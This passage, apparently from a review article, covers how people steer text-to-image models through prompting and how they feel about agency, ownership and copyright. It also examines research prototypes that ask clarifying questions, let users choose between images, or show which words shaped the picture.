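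Repeated sessions by the same people also provide less information than the total suggests. If ρ is the correlation between sessions by one person, then 30 sessions from each of 20 people are worth about

600 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent sessions. With a correlation of 0.2, that is only 88. The 21.1% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and four rounds might not really be more common than three or five.

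*TDRI* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Twin-Co and reports the same 21.1% peak, but at five rounds instead of four. Both papers give identical satisfaction figures and times for two, four, six and eight rounds. Their CLIP scores are very different, rising from 0.72 to 0.81 in one paper and from 0.18 to 0.34 in the other, though the papers may have used CLIP in different ways. Wang and colleagues explain that removing a component of the earlier system left its performance unchanged. That might explain the matching figures, but not why the peak moved from five rounds to four. The two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

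In the Twin-Co paper, the voting shares for nine methods add up to 120.5%, so they can't come from a vote in which each person chose one method.

The figures in He and colleagues' paper conflict more directly. Three tables give the full system a CLIP score of 0.45, while another table and the text give 0.92. For the version without reinforcement learning, the score is 0.28 in a table and 0.83 in the text. One table lists 0.81 and 4.48 as measures of visual difference and predicted preference, but the text gives them as a CLIP score and an aesthetic score, so they are probably in the wrong rows. The satisfaction rating varies less. It is 4.70 in three tables and 4.73 in another, though the text gives 4.82 for a version that has 4.70 in its table. These mistakes make it hard to rely on a difference of a few tenths, though they don't prove that the ratings are wrong.

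### Professional designers who got stuck

Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) asked more specific questions in an independent study, *When Designers Sweat*. They gave 16 professional designers, all with at least six months' experience with AI tools, an hour to develop a concept for a hand-held blender using the tools they normally used. The designers rated a series of statements from 1 to 5 before and after the task.

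Afterwards, the designers felt reasonably well understood on average but weren't happy with their results. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, they rated the difficulty of making the AI understand their ideas at 2.88 and their frustration at not finding a way to reach their goals at 2.56. They agreed more strongly, at 3.94, that there were details they couldn't generate. They gave 3.27 to the statement that the AI's output matched the brief they had in mind, and 2.73 to being satisfied with their final concepts.

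The one-hour limit may explain part of this, since 14 of the 16 designers had little or no time to refine their work. Before the task, the designers had rated their general satisfaction with AI results at 3.69, but ratings showed no statistically significant change in any of the five groups of statements.

The questionnaire also offers a rough check on whether these feelings go together. For a group of k statements with an average correlation of r between them, a common measure of consistency called Cronbach's alpha is approximately

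α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

One group of four statements covered matching the brief, reworking ideas, getting better results and being satisfied. Its alpha after the task was 0.402, which implies an average correlation between statements of only about 0.14. The group about difficulties, which covered being misunderstood, missing details, frustration and getting stuck, had an alpha of 0.787, implying an average correlation of about 0.48. These are loose estimates because there were so few designers. They suggest that people who feel misunderstood also tend to feel frustrated and stuck, but that a picture can match the brief without pleasing the person who wrote it.

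Cavallin and Spagnol also watched recordings for what they call communication loops, in which a designer kept changing a prompt to get the desired output. Every loop happened while a designer was generating images, and none while discussing ideas with a chat model. Four designers had no loops, and two had five or more. The loops lasted from less than a minute to several minutes. Designers who often got stuck were visibly frustrated and often switched to another tool partway through.

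Novices might get stuck more often than designers, or they might settle for pictures that a designer would reject. The most useful figure would be the share of ordinary users who feel understood, or able to adjust the picture, when they stop prompting. Research on current systems doesn't yet seem to provide it.

### Agency, control, ownership and authorship

Psychologists use the term sense of agency for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) measured it separately from the related feelings of control (the felt ability to direct the creative process), ownership (the feeling that a work is one's own) and authorship (the willingness to claim public credit for it).

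One study tested a Google DeepMind prototype that shows users its assumptions and asks questions before it makes a picture, story or video. Eight people from the same institution used it for 30 minutes. Five worked in AI research or engineering and the other three were designers or user researchers, so none was a typical novice. Participants rated the prototype on a scale where 1 meant it weakened the feeling being rated, 3 meant no change, and 5 meant it strengthened the feeling. They also compared it with their usual AI tools, though not everyone answered every question.

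| Feeling | Average rating | Standard deviation | More than with usual tools | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.09 | 0.84 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Control | 3.89 | 0.69 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ownership | 3.22 | 1.49 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Authorship | 2.75 | 1.13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The study can't show how common these feelings are, because it had only eight participants, all insiders, or that the prototype caused them, because it had no control group. Still, the participants clearly separated control from ownership. Half reported high ownership. Another felt none, because the system had offered options at every step, and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. One other participant said their sense of ownership might have been stronger if they had started with their own idea instead of exploring.

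After answering ten questions about boots and trees, the secretary might similarly get a suitable icon and feel strongly in control, but still feel that the software designed it.

Users' sense of agency can also change during a session, so a single rating at the end would not show how it varied. In a 2025 study by Rafner and colleagues, summarised by Wang and Pushkarna, people thought aloud while making images and texts with AI. Participants' sense of agency rose and fell with how well they could steer the output towards their original intent.

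#### Whether effort creates ownership

Research on writing gives some support to the idea that people feel more ownership when they put more work into a prompt. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes experiments in which people wrote prompts for short stories, using interfaces that encouraged them to write more. The researchers measured ownership by averaging ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, and found that longer prompts can go with a stronger sense of ownership.

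*Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for AI-generated apps meant to help people change their behaviour. People felt the most ownership when the software tailored the app to a profile of them without further input from them. Mental demand was higher and ownership lower in both conditions that also let people shape the app themselves. The paper concludes that ownership came from recognising oneself in the app, not from the work of making it.

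These findings may be compatible. A longer story prompt contains more of the writer's own ideas, so the writer can recognise more of them in the story. Ten rounds of trying to remove a sunset also take effort, but they add none of the secretary's own ideas to the icon. Neither study involved images, so applying this explanation to image generation is still a guess.

### Why people feel unable to steer

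#### The same words give different pictures

People can find an image model controllable even when they have trouble predicting its output. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for exploring textures, people who used Google's Nano Banana found it controllable when they could describe the target clearly, but they also found it difficult to imagine the result before seeing it.

Random variation probably contributes to this, but the evidence is indirect. Limiting the seeds in the copying test brought people closer to their goals, though the analysis measured similarity, not whether people felt in control. People sometimes welcome unpredictability. Participants in the *OnomaCompass* study enjoyed surprises such as the spoon the model added when one person turned a vase into pudding. A surprise presumably feels like a loss of control mainly when it affects something the user cares about.

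#### Nobody shows which words mattered

If a user changes three words in a prompt and the picture gets worse, nothing on the screen shows which word was responsible, so the user has to experiment. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) reports on interviews with eight artists and hobbyists, who relied on trial and error and were persistently confused by the tools' terminology. In a follow-up survey with 159 responses, the most popular way to learn was from other people's tutorials, closely followed by experimenting alone.

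Showing people how the system interprets their words seems to help, but more information isn't always better. All eight of Wang and Pushkarna's participants said that the prototype's questions gave them more agency than their usual tools. Only four said the same of an editable diagram of the system's assumptions, and two said it gave them less. One designer found the diagram hard to use because its structure didn't match how they were thinking. The diagram's weaker results suggest that missing information isn't the only problem.

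#### Progress disappears

The secretary could easily feel powerless if fixing the colour removed the rounded frame, and drift makes such losses likely over many edits. Wang and colleagues report that 90% of Twin-Co users were satisfied when editing an existing image, compared with 78% when generating one from scratch, and that editing took 9 minutes instead of 12. But they describe generating from scratch as having no dialogue turns, so the difference could come from the chance to give feedback as much as from keeping earlier progress.

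*Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) compares ChatGPT with an experimental interface that separated brainstorming from refinement and turned the changes people wanted into visible options. Each participant used both. Participants found the experimental interface more controllable and felt that its images matched their intentions better. This is good evidence that a single line of chat messages is part of the problem, but the interface changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preserving earlier work.

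#### People blame their own prompts

Non-expert users may conclude that they are bad at prompting. This would be understandable, since Cavallin and Spagnol note from earlier research that people rarely get feedback on whether the prompt or the model was at fault. But it would often be wrong, because judges in the copying test found that more than half the time, people's prompts described the goal better than they described the result.

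There is little direct evidence on how often people blame themselves when a model doesn't follow their prompts. Cavallin and Spagnol's designers gave 3.75 out of 5 to the statement that experience had helped them communicate with the AI during the task, compared with 2.94 for a similar statement beforehand. Someone who credits experience for success may well blame inexperience for failure, but the questionnaire didn't ask about that. One of Wang and Pushkarna's participants blamed the software, saying that AI tools diminish agency when the tools still don't understand after several attempts. But that participant worked in AI research and engineering, and someone without that background, such as a secretary, may be less confident that the software is at fault.

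Missing feedback on words and lost progress are the best supported of the four explanations, because changing the interface changed how people felt. Researchers could isolate the effect of random variation by giving one group fixed seeds and another changing seeds, without telling either group, and asking both how much control they felt. They could test self-blame by showing users good and bad pictures from the same prompt and asking what caused the difference.

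### Whether prompting makes someone an author

Copyright depends on how much control a person actually had, not how much they felt they had. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of generally available systems enough control to make them authors of the output.

The Office reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the system determines how to express them, and that the same prompt can produce many different pictures. Repeatedly revising a prompt didn't change its view, because the user is still waiting to see what the system returns. People can still get protection for their own work if it remains visible in the output, and for creative selection, arrangement or modification of generated material. The Office said its answer might change if future systems give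 users more control.

Critics object that human artists don't control everything either. A photographer may not plan every leaf in a landscape, and the painter Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop would land. The US Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement, and applied the paint with his own body. That distinction is fair when someone types six words and accepts the result, but less convincing when someone works through dozens of pictures towards a definite idea. The artist Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a picture in Midjourney, sued in 2024 after the Office refused to register it without a disclaimer for the AI-generated parts.

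The Beijing Internet Court weighed such effort differently in 2023, when it ruled that copyright protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had made creative choices in selecting and adjusting the prompts and settings.

In the best-known American case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture with his AI system as its only author. An appeals court rejected this in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler had named the machine as the author, the ruling didn't decide how much prompting, if any, could make a person the author.

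Mills also describes the Office's earlier decision on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which protected the text and the human author's arrangement but not the individual AI-generated images. By the same reasoning, the secretary probably couldn't claim American copyright in an icon made only by prompting, however many turns it took. If the secretary drew the boot by hand, uploaded it and kept it recognisable in the finished icon, the drawing itself could qualify for copyright.

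## Questions, image choices and other ways to steer

Rewriting a prompt is a poor way to correct a picture if the user can't name what is wrong, or if the model ignores part of the correction. Researchers have therefore tried easier tasks for users, such as answering questions, picking the closest of several images, or adjusting controls that show what each word did. These methods also take some time or practice, and most of them need far more computation.

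### Asking before drawing

A system could ask the hiking club's secretary where the club walks before it draws anything. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind prototypes that do this with an editable diagram called a belief graph. A language model reads the prompt and lists the things likely to be in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, each with a probability. In a sample screen for a prompt about a rabbit chasing a dog, the graph gives the rabbit a 61% chance of being brown and a 52% chance of being small.

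The software picks something uncertain, such as the rabbit's size, and the language model turns it into a question with a few suggested answers. When the user answers, the language model adds the answer to the prompt and updates the graph. An ordinary image model then draws from the new prompt. People can also ignore the questions and edit the graph directly. The secretary could open it, find a mountain marked as very likely, and remove it before seeing any pictures.

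The graph shows the language model's guesses about what the user wants, not how the image model works. Changes to the graph reach the image model only as words in a prompt, so a user who removes a mountain from the graph could still get one in the picture.

More than 90% of the people in Hahn and colleagues' study expected such questions to be helpful, and about 85% found the graphs helpful. (The paper's abstract gives at least 90% for both.) These figures mostly reflect people's opinions of the idea. Participants also compared images, and preferred the prototypes' images to those from a single prompt in more than 80% of 550 cases. In tests with simulated users, a model that answers questions about pictures scored how well the images matched a full description of the target. Within five turns, the prototypes' images scored at least twice as high as those from a single prompt.

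Both comparisons favour the prototypes, because the answers supplied details that the single prompt left out. They show that the answers contained useful information, but not that answering five questions works better than rewriting the prompt five times.

### The most informative question

The sample screen with the rabbit lists 23 possible questions, and few people would answer them all. Wen and colleagues' method, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, is designed to present the most useful questions first. Their worked example is an app icon for a hiking club.

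The software keeps a list of known requirements, which at first contains only what the user typed. A language model then imagines several complete designs that fit the list. Suppose it imagines ten icons, of which seven show a mountain, one a boot, one a backpack and one a trail. The software takes 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the probabilities of the user's answers to a question about the main object. It does the same for other open features and gives each possible question a score:

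score = importance × entropy

entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy measures how much information an answer provides on average. If four answers are equally likely, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or about 1.36 bits, which is lower because the software can already guess the likely answer. Ten questions, each with four equally likely answers, would supply the 20 bits needed to pick out the imaginary icon with ten attributes.

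Importance is an estimate of how much a feature affects whether the picture suits the user. Suppose the ground texture has four equally likely values but an importance of 0.2, while the main object has an importance of 0.9. The scores are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.9 × 1.36 = 1.22, so the software asks about the main object.

The software shows the question with one picture for each answer, such as a mountain, a backpack, a boot and a trail. All the pictures use the same seed, and their prompts differ only in the part that describes the feature, which should keep the pictures broadly similar in other respects. The user clicks on one, or chooses "Other" and types a different answer. The software adds the answer to the list, the language model generates new designs that fit the list, and the process repeats. The user can edit the list at any time. When the user asks for a picture, the language model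 turns the list into a full prompt suited to the image model.

One person started with a 21-word description of a bedroom and had a 160-word prompt by the sixth picture. The person asked for a fireplace at the start, and the later additions included a pale stone surround for it and lights under the furniture.

The method can fail the secretary because it asks only where the language model is uncertain. Suppose the model assigns a 97% probability to a hiking icon having a mountain and 1% to each of three other answers. The entropy is then only 0.24 bits, so the software will probably ask about something else, even though a club that walks in flat woodland needs this question. People with unusual wishes have the most to gain from a question about the usual choice, but they are unlikely to get one. They can still add "no mountain" or "woodland" to the list, but they have to notice and describe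 the problem themselves.

Choosing questions by calculation also seems to matter less than asking questions at all. Wen and colleagues tested both with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks. The original prompts produced an average DreamSim similarity of 0.554 to the reference images, where higher means closer, and automatic rewriting barely changed it, at 0.557. When a language model asked whatever questions it thought best, similarity rose to 0.611. Calculated questions raised it to 0.621 and got results in fewer rounds, which would help users with limited patience.

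### What 128 people thought of the questions

Wen and colleagues also ran a study with 128 people recruited through Prolific. Half used Adaptive Prompt Elicitation and half wrote and revised prompts by hand, and everyone had up to 15 minutes. Each person got one of eight kinds of task, such as making a poster, a logo or an app icon, and decided for themselves what the image should look like.

The people who answered questions reported 19.8% higher perceived alignment between their intent and the result. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated pairs of statements about the three gaps in the gulf of envisioning and the system's overall support. The four scores added up to 21.84 out of 28 with questions and 18.23 without, a rise of about 0.9 points per score. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. The same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would have given 25%.

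The 0.9-point rise is large enough to take seriously, and it comes from people pursuing their own ideas, unlike in the copying tests. But the users were rating how well the system supported them as well as the pictures, and nobody else judged the results. Some of the rise may reflect how much users liked being asked questions.

The questions didn't noticeably increase the workload. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in mental demand, effort, frustration or three other measures. A study of this size could miss a small difference, but it should have detected a large one.

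People who answered questions needed an average of 4.88 generated images to reach a satisfactory result, compared with 8.06 for those who didn't. But they also answered about 10.6 questions each, and every question came with its own example pictures, so the system generated more pictures overall. Participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful. Some wanted to skip questions or go back, and some found the system slow.

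### When a question is worth the trouble

A question is worth asking if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of answering. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as

value = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result without it

Suppose the secretary needs two more minutes of attempts whenever the software guesses the wrong main object. If four objects are equally likely, a guess is wrong 75% of the time, so asking which one the secretary wants saves an average of 90 seconds. If one object has a 70% chance of being right, guessing it is wrong 30% of the time, and asking saves an average of 36 seconds. Asking is worthwhile in both cases if answering takes ten seconds. Asking about the texture of the ground saves nothing if the secretary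 would accept any texture, even if the software has no basis for choosing one.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into individual details, hid between one and fifteen, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user had the full description but revealed a detail only when asked about it. The model's reward was the share of hidden details in its final prompt.

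The untrained model recovered 28% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78%. Without any questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

The skill carried over to real people, though the benefit was much smaller. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph that stayed visible throughout. In each round, they wrote a prompt, answered as many questions as they liked (up to fifteen), and then got one picture. Each person used both the trained and untrained models, in different rounds.

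With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions and finished in 7.3 minutes, compared with 4.90 questions and 8.9 minutes with the untrained one. Their pictures were also closer to the photograph. The trained model's questions raised cosine similarity by 0.016 over a picture made from the original prompt, while the untrained model's raised it by 0.0085. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267 despite having fewer questions.

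This experiment compared two ways of asking questions. No participants spent the same seven minutes rewriting a prompt by hand, so it can't show whether answering questions is a better use of time than rewriting. It does show that people leave things out even with the goal in front of them. Their first prompts had a median length of 74 words, and questions still recovered useful details. A much shorter prompt, such as six words about a hiking club, leaves far more to ask about.

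A system can also save effort by making a rough version first and asking the user about its visible flaws. *ProactGen* (2026) does this for video, using a quick draft made with only a few denoising steps. One round of questions took about as long as one round of automatic rewriting and brought the video closer to a hidden target than several rounds of competing methods did. The users were simulated, so that timing doesn't include how long a person would take to watch the draft and answer.

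### Choosing the closest image

Some wishes are hard to put into words, even in answer to a good question. In the image steering method of Vafa and colleagues, the user types one prompt and then only chooses between pictures. In each of four rounds, the system shows two variations of the current picture, and the user picks one or keeps the current one.

The system makes a variation by mixing the current picture's starting noise, z, with fresh noise, ε:

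new noise = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √[(1 − s)² + s²]

The number s sets how much the noise changes, and the division keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. At s = 0.1, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, so the picture should change little. At s = 0.5, the correlation is 0.71, and at s = 1 the noise is completely new, as if the user had tried another seed.

Large changes let people explore but can lose a nearly finished picture, and small ones may never get them to the goal. Vafa and colleagues trained the system to choose the size of the change for each round. Running 60,000 practice sessions with real people would have been expensive, so they used a simulated user that had the goal image and always chose the picture closest to it, as measured by DreamSim. The system tried different sizes and increasingly used those that had produced the largest gain in similarity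 to the goal between the first and last pictures. The system never had access to the goal image, just as it wouldn't with a real user.

The team then tested the method with 500 people on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some goals came from ordinary image captions, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain in DreamSim similarity.

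| Method | Ordinary images, last beat first | Ordinary images, average gain | Tiles, last beat first | Tiles, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 0.025 | 56% | 0.029 |
| Choosing images, random suggestions | 62% | 0.040 | 67% | 0.053 |
| Choosing images, trained suggestions | 74% | 0.053 | 71% | 0.072 |

Vafa and colleagues describe this as a more than 2x improvement over text, comparing how much each method increased similarity to the goal. On ordinary images, the gain was 0.053 with trained suggestions and 0.025 with rewriting, a ratio of 2.1. The final pictures were far less than twice as similar to the goal. If the first picture had a similarity of 0.600, rewriting would bring it to 0.625 and trained suggestions to 0.653. The standard errors of the two gains are 0.010 and 0.008, so the factor of two is approximate. For ordinary images, the difference between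 trained and random suggestions could be due to chance.

The comparison also gives people who chose between images two advantages that have little to do with whether they steered with words or pictures. They saw nine pictures, while people who rewrote prompts saw five. They could also keep a good picture until a better one appeared, whereas each new prompt replaced the previous picture, and the test scored the fifth even if the third was the best. Letting people return to their best picture would probably raise the scores for rewriting, and it would be closer to how people save images they like.

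Still, making it easy to keep a good picture is useful, and the secretary would have been glad to keep the rounded frame. Choosing images also takes less thought than rewriting a prompt, and it worked on tile patterns that most people would struggle to describe.

The main limit of choosing between images is that the prompt stays the same. If "hiking" produces a mountain from nearly every seed, a user who wants something else can mostly only choose between mountains. Pranav M R and colleagues mention a similar limit in APPO, which infers changes to the prompt from the images people prefer. Its developers acknowledge that recovering a missing main object remains difficult because there are so many possibilities. Choosing images is therefore better for settling how a subject looks than for specifying what it is.

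### PASTA

*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's PASTA, an agent that varies the words of the prompt as well. A language model expands a short prompt into 25 versions in five categories, such as rephrasings, added details, or different breeds of dog. A second, trained model predicts how satisfied the user would eventually be with each version. PASTA keeps four, each from a different category, so that the choices differ. An image model draws four pictures from each, and the user picks the group with the best picture. The language model uses that choice to write the next 25 prompts, and the session ends after five turns.

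The user doesn't see the expanded prompts and never has to write another prompt. PASTA could show the secretary a boot, a signpost and a forest path even if the secretary never said that the mountain was wrong. The drawback is that the system may have to generate up to 80 pictures per session, and the user has to look at them all.

To train PASTA, Google had about 100 paid raters complete more than 7,000 sessions. They could add a comment of up to 12 words at each turn, but most didn't. Clicking may be easier than writing a comment, although raters paid to complete many sessions also had a reason to hurry.

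The team used these sessions and public data on image preferences to build simulated users with different tastes, such as for animals or food, and generated another 30,000 sessions with them. PASTA worked best when trained on both real and simulated sessions. When trained only on simulated ones, it did slightly worse than the language model it was compared with, Gemini 1.5 Flash without such training.

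Google has reported the main result in two different ways. Nabati and colleagues write that PASTA's final images received an "85% relative improvement" over the untrained model's. In a later blog post, Tennenholtz and Boutilier (2025), in *A collaborative approach to image generation*, write that 85% of raters preferred PASTA's images. These needn't mean the same thing. If PASTA won 1.85 times as often as the other model, it won

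1.85 / (1.85 + 1) ≈ 65%

of the comparisons. Nabati and colleagues also report a 20% relative improvement when they switched to the Flux image model without retraining PASTA. On the same reading, that would be a win rate of about 55%, not far above chance.

The two accounts also disagree about training on real sessions alone, which beat the untrained model according to the paper but not according to the blog post. In both, the full version of PASTA did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Because the untrained model also offered choices, the test measures the benefit of training and doesn't compare choosing images with writing prompts.

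### Showing what each word did

All of these methods relieve people of writing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead built PromptCharm to reduce the guesswork for novices writing prompts. It uses the image model's attention values to show how much each word influenced the picture. Words with more influence have a darker background, and pointing at a word highlights the parts of the picture it influenced.

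Each word also has a slider that multiplies its attention by a number between 0.5 and 2. In one example, the prompt asks for a wolf sitting next to a human child, but the picture has several wolves and no child. Pointing at "wolf" highlights a large part of the picture, and halving the attention to that word produces one wolf and one child. The secretary could point at "hiking", see the mountain highlighted, and learn which word had brought it in. An ordinary prompt box doesn't give this feedback. However, the highlight shows only where a word affected the picture, not what would have appeared without it.

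PromptCharm also rewrites prompts, offers a gallery of styles, lets people redraw a marked area and keeps earlier versions for comparison. The team tested it with two groups of 12 people. Everyone used the full system and two simpler ones, one with automatic rewriting and one with just a plain text box. All three kept earlier versions.

One group tried to copy three target pictures. Similarity to the targets, measured with SSIM, averaged 0.648 with the full system, 0.574 with automatic rewriting and 0.479 with the text box. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, so it can give a picture a lower score just because an animal stands slightly further left. For the simplest target, automatic rewriting did as well as the full system. The controls helped with the two pictures that contained several objects, where image models more often go wrong.

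The other group designed their own pictures of a given subject. They rated how well the results matched their expectations at 5.9 out of 7 with PromptCharm, 4.8 with automatic rewriting and 4.4 with the text box. Neither group found the full system significantly more mentally demanding. People particularly liked the attention slider, but they had all the features at once, so the study can't show how much the slider or the highlighted words contributed.

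#### Sliders and sketches

Other systems also give users direct control over things that are hard to describe in words. Wen and colleagues mention AdaptiveSliders, which lets users adjust a concept by degrees, and PromptPaint and SketchFlex, which let them constrain a picture with sketches.

A slider seems well suited to short requests such as "a bit friendlier" or "slightly simpler", which even good editing models handle less reliably. A sketch can put the boot to the left of the trees without relying on the model to interpret "left". Similarly, a mask can mark a place and a reference image can show a look. But the user has to know which tool fits the problem, and a friendliness slider won't help someone who hasn't realised that the sunset is what makes the icon wrong.

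### When the choices shape the wish

One participant in Wen and colleagues' study hadn't thought about lighting until they were asked about it, but had a clear preference once they saw the options. Either the question uncovered an existing preference or the options created one. The participant probably couldn't tell which, and the difference hardly matters for a birthday card.

A narrow set of options can leave out what the user would have preferred. If the system offers the secretary only a mountain, a backpack, a boot and a trail, the club may end up with a boot because nobody thought of a fern. Participants in the study chose "Other" for only 31 of 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 people never used it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options covered most people's preferences, but also that typing an answer may have been too much trouble. The example pictures could also influence people,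 who may choose the boot over the trail because its picture looks better.

People may also check the result less carefully after answering questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested this with a text assistant. People who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences. They also reported fewer errors in the answers, though that difference was only a tendency. If the same happens with images, a secretary who has just answered ten questions about trees may not notice a missing letter in the club's name.

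This is a good reason not to rely only on ratings of perceived alignment. But it doesn't explain the results of the copying tests, where the goal was fixed. People got closer to that goal with Vafa and colleagues' image choices and with Pranav M R and colleagues' better questions, so these methods do more than make people feel satisfied. To find out how far they also shape what people want, researchers could give two groups the same task with different sets of options, then compare what the groups end up wanting.

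### Whether the extra controls suit experts better

Visible controls need some explanation. The 24 people who tested PromptCharm were beginners at prompting, with no more than a year's experience with image models, but all came from the mailing lists of electrical engineering and computer science departments, and most were graduate students. An instruction such as "adjust the model's attention" was presumably clearer to them than it would be to people without technical training. Wen and colleagues also warn that attention maps and spatial controls may demand technical or artistic skills that novices lack.

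Questions with pictures, by contrast, seem to help less experienced users more. In Wen and colleagues' study, people who used image models less than weekly scored their alignment at 17.56 out of 28 when they wrote prompts by hand, and more frequent users scored it at 19.73. With questions, both groups scored about 21.8. The less experienced users gained about twice as much, as one would hope from a method that handles the part of the work that needs practice. However, the difference in benefit wasn't statistically significant, and the study had too few frequent users to establish it.

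The practical answer may be to combine the methods and let people ignore what they don't need. In Wen and colleagues' system, most users just clicked on answers, but they could also see and edit the list of requirements. Edits and additions to the list made up only 13% of all actions, but one participant said it showed that the AI had understood the request, so a control can be useful even if people rarely use it.

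### What people can already use

Simpler versions of these methods are available to the public. In version 8.1, Midjourney's quick draft mode returns 24 small pictures per prompt, and users can ask for variations of the one they like, which is close to image steering without the trained suggestions. ChatGPT accepts rough sketches and comments on a picture. Wang and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion Web UI, a free program for running open models, has attention maps and adjustable word weights. But users have to type a word to see its map and add brackets and a decimal number to change its weight, which will put off most non-experts.

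The systems trained to choose questions or suggestions seem to have remained research projects. Hahn et al. and Wen et al. have published their code, and Google has released the data behind PASTA. Wang and Pushkarna tested Google DeepMind's 2026 prototype only with insiders.

Anyone with a chat model can already get part of the benefit by telling it to ask a few questions before it draws. In Wen and colleagues' simulations, questions chosen by the model's own judgement worked nearly as well as those chosen by calculation. Users can also ask the model to check obvious assumptions, because a model that strongly associates hiking with mountains is otherwise unlikely to ask whether the picture should include them.
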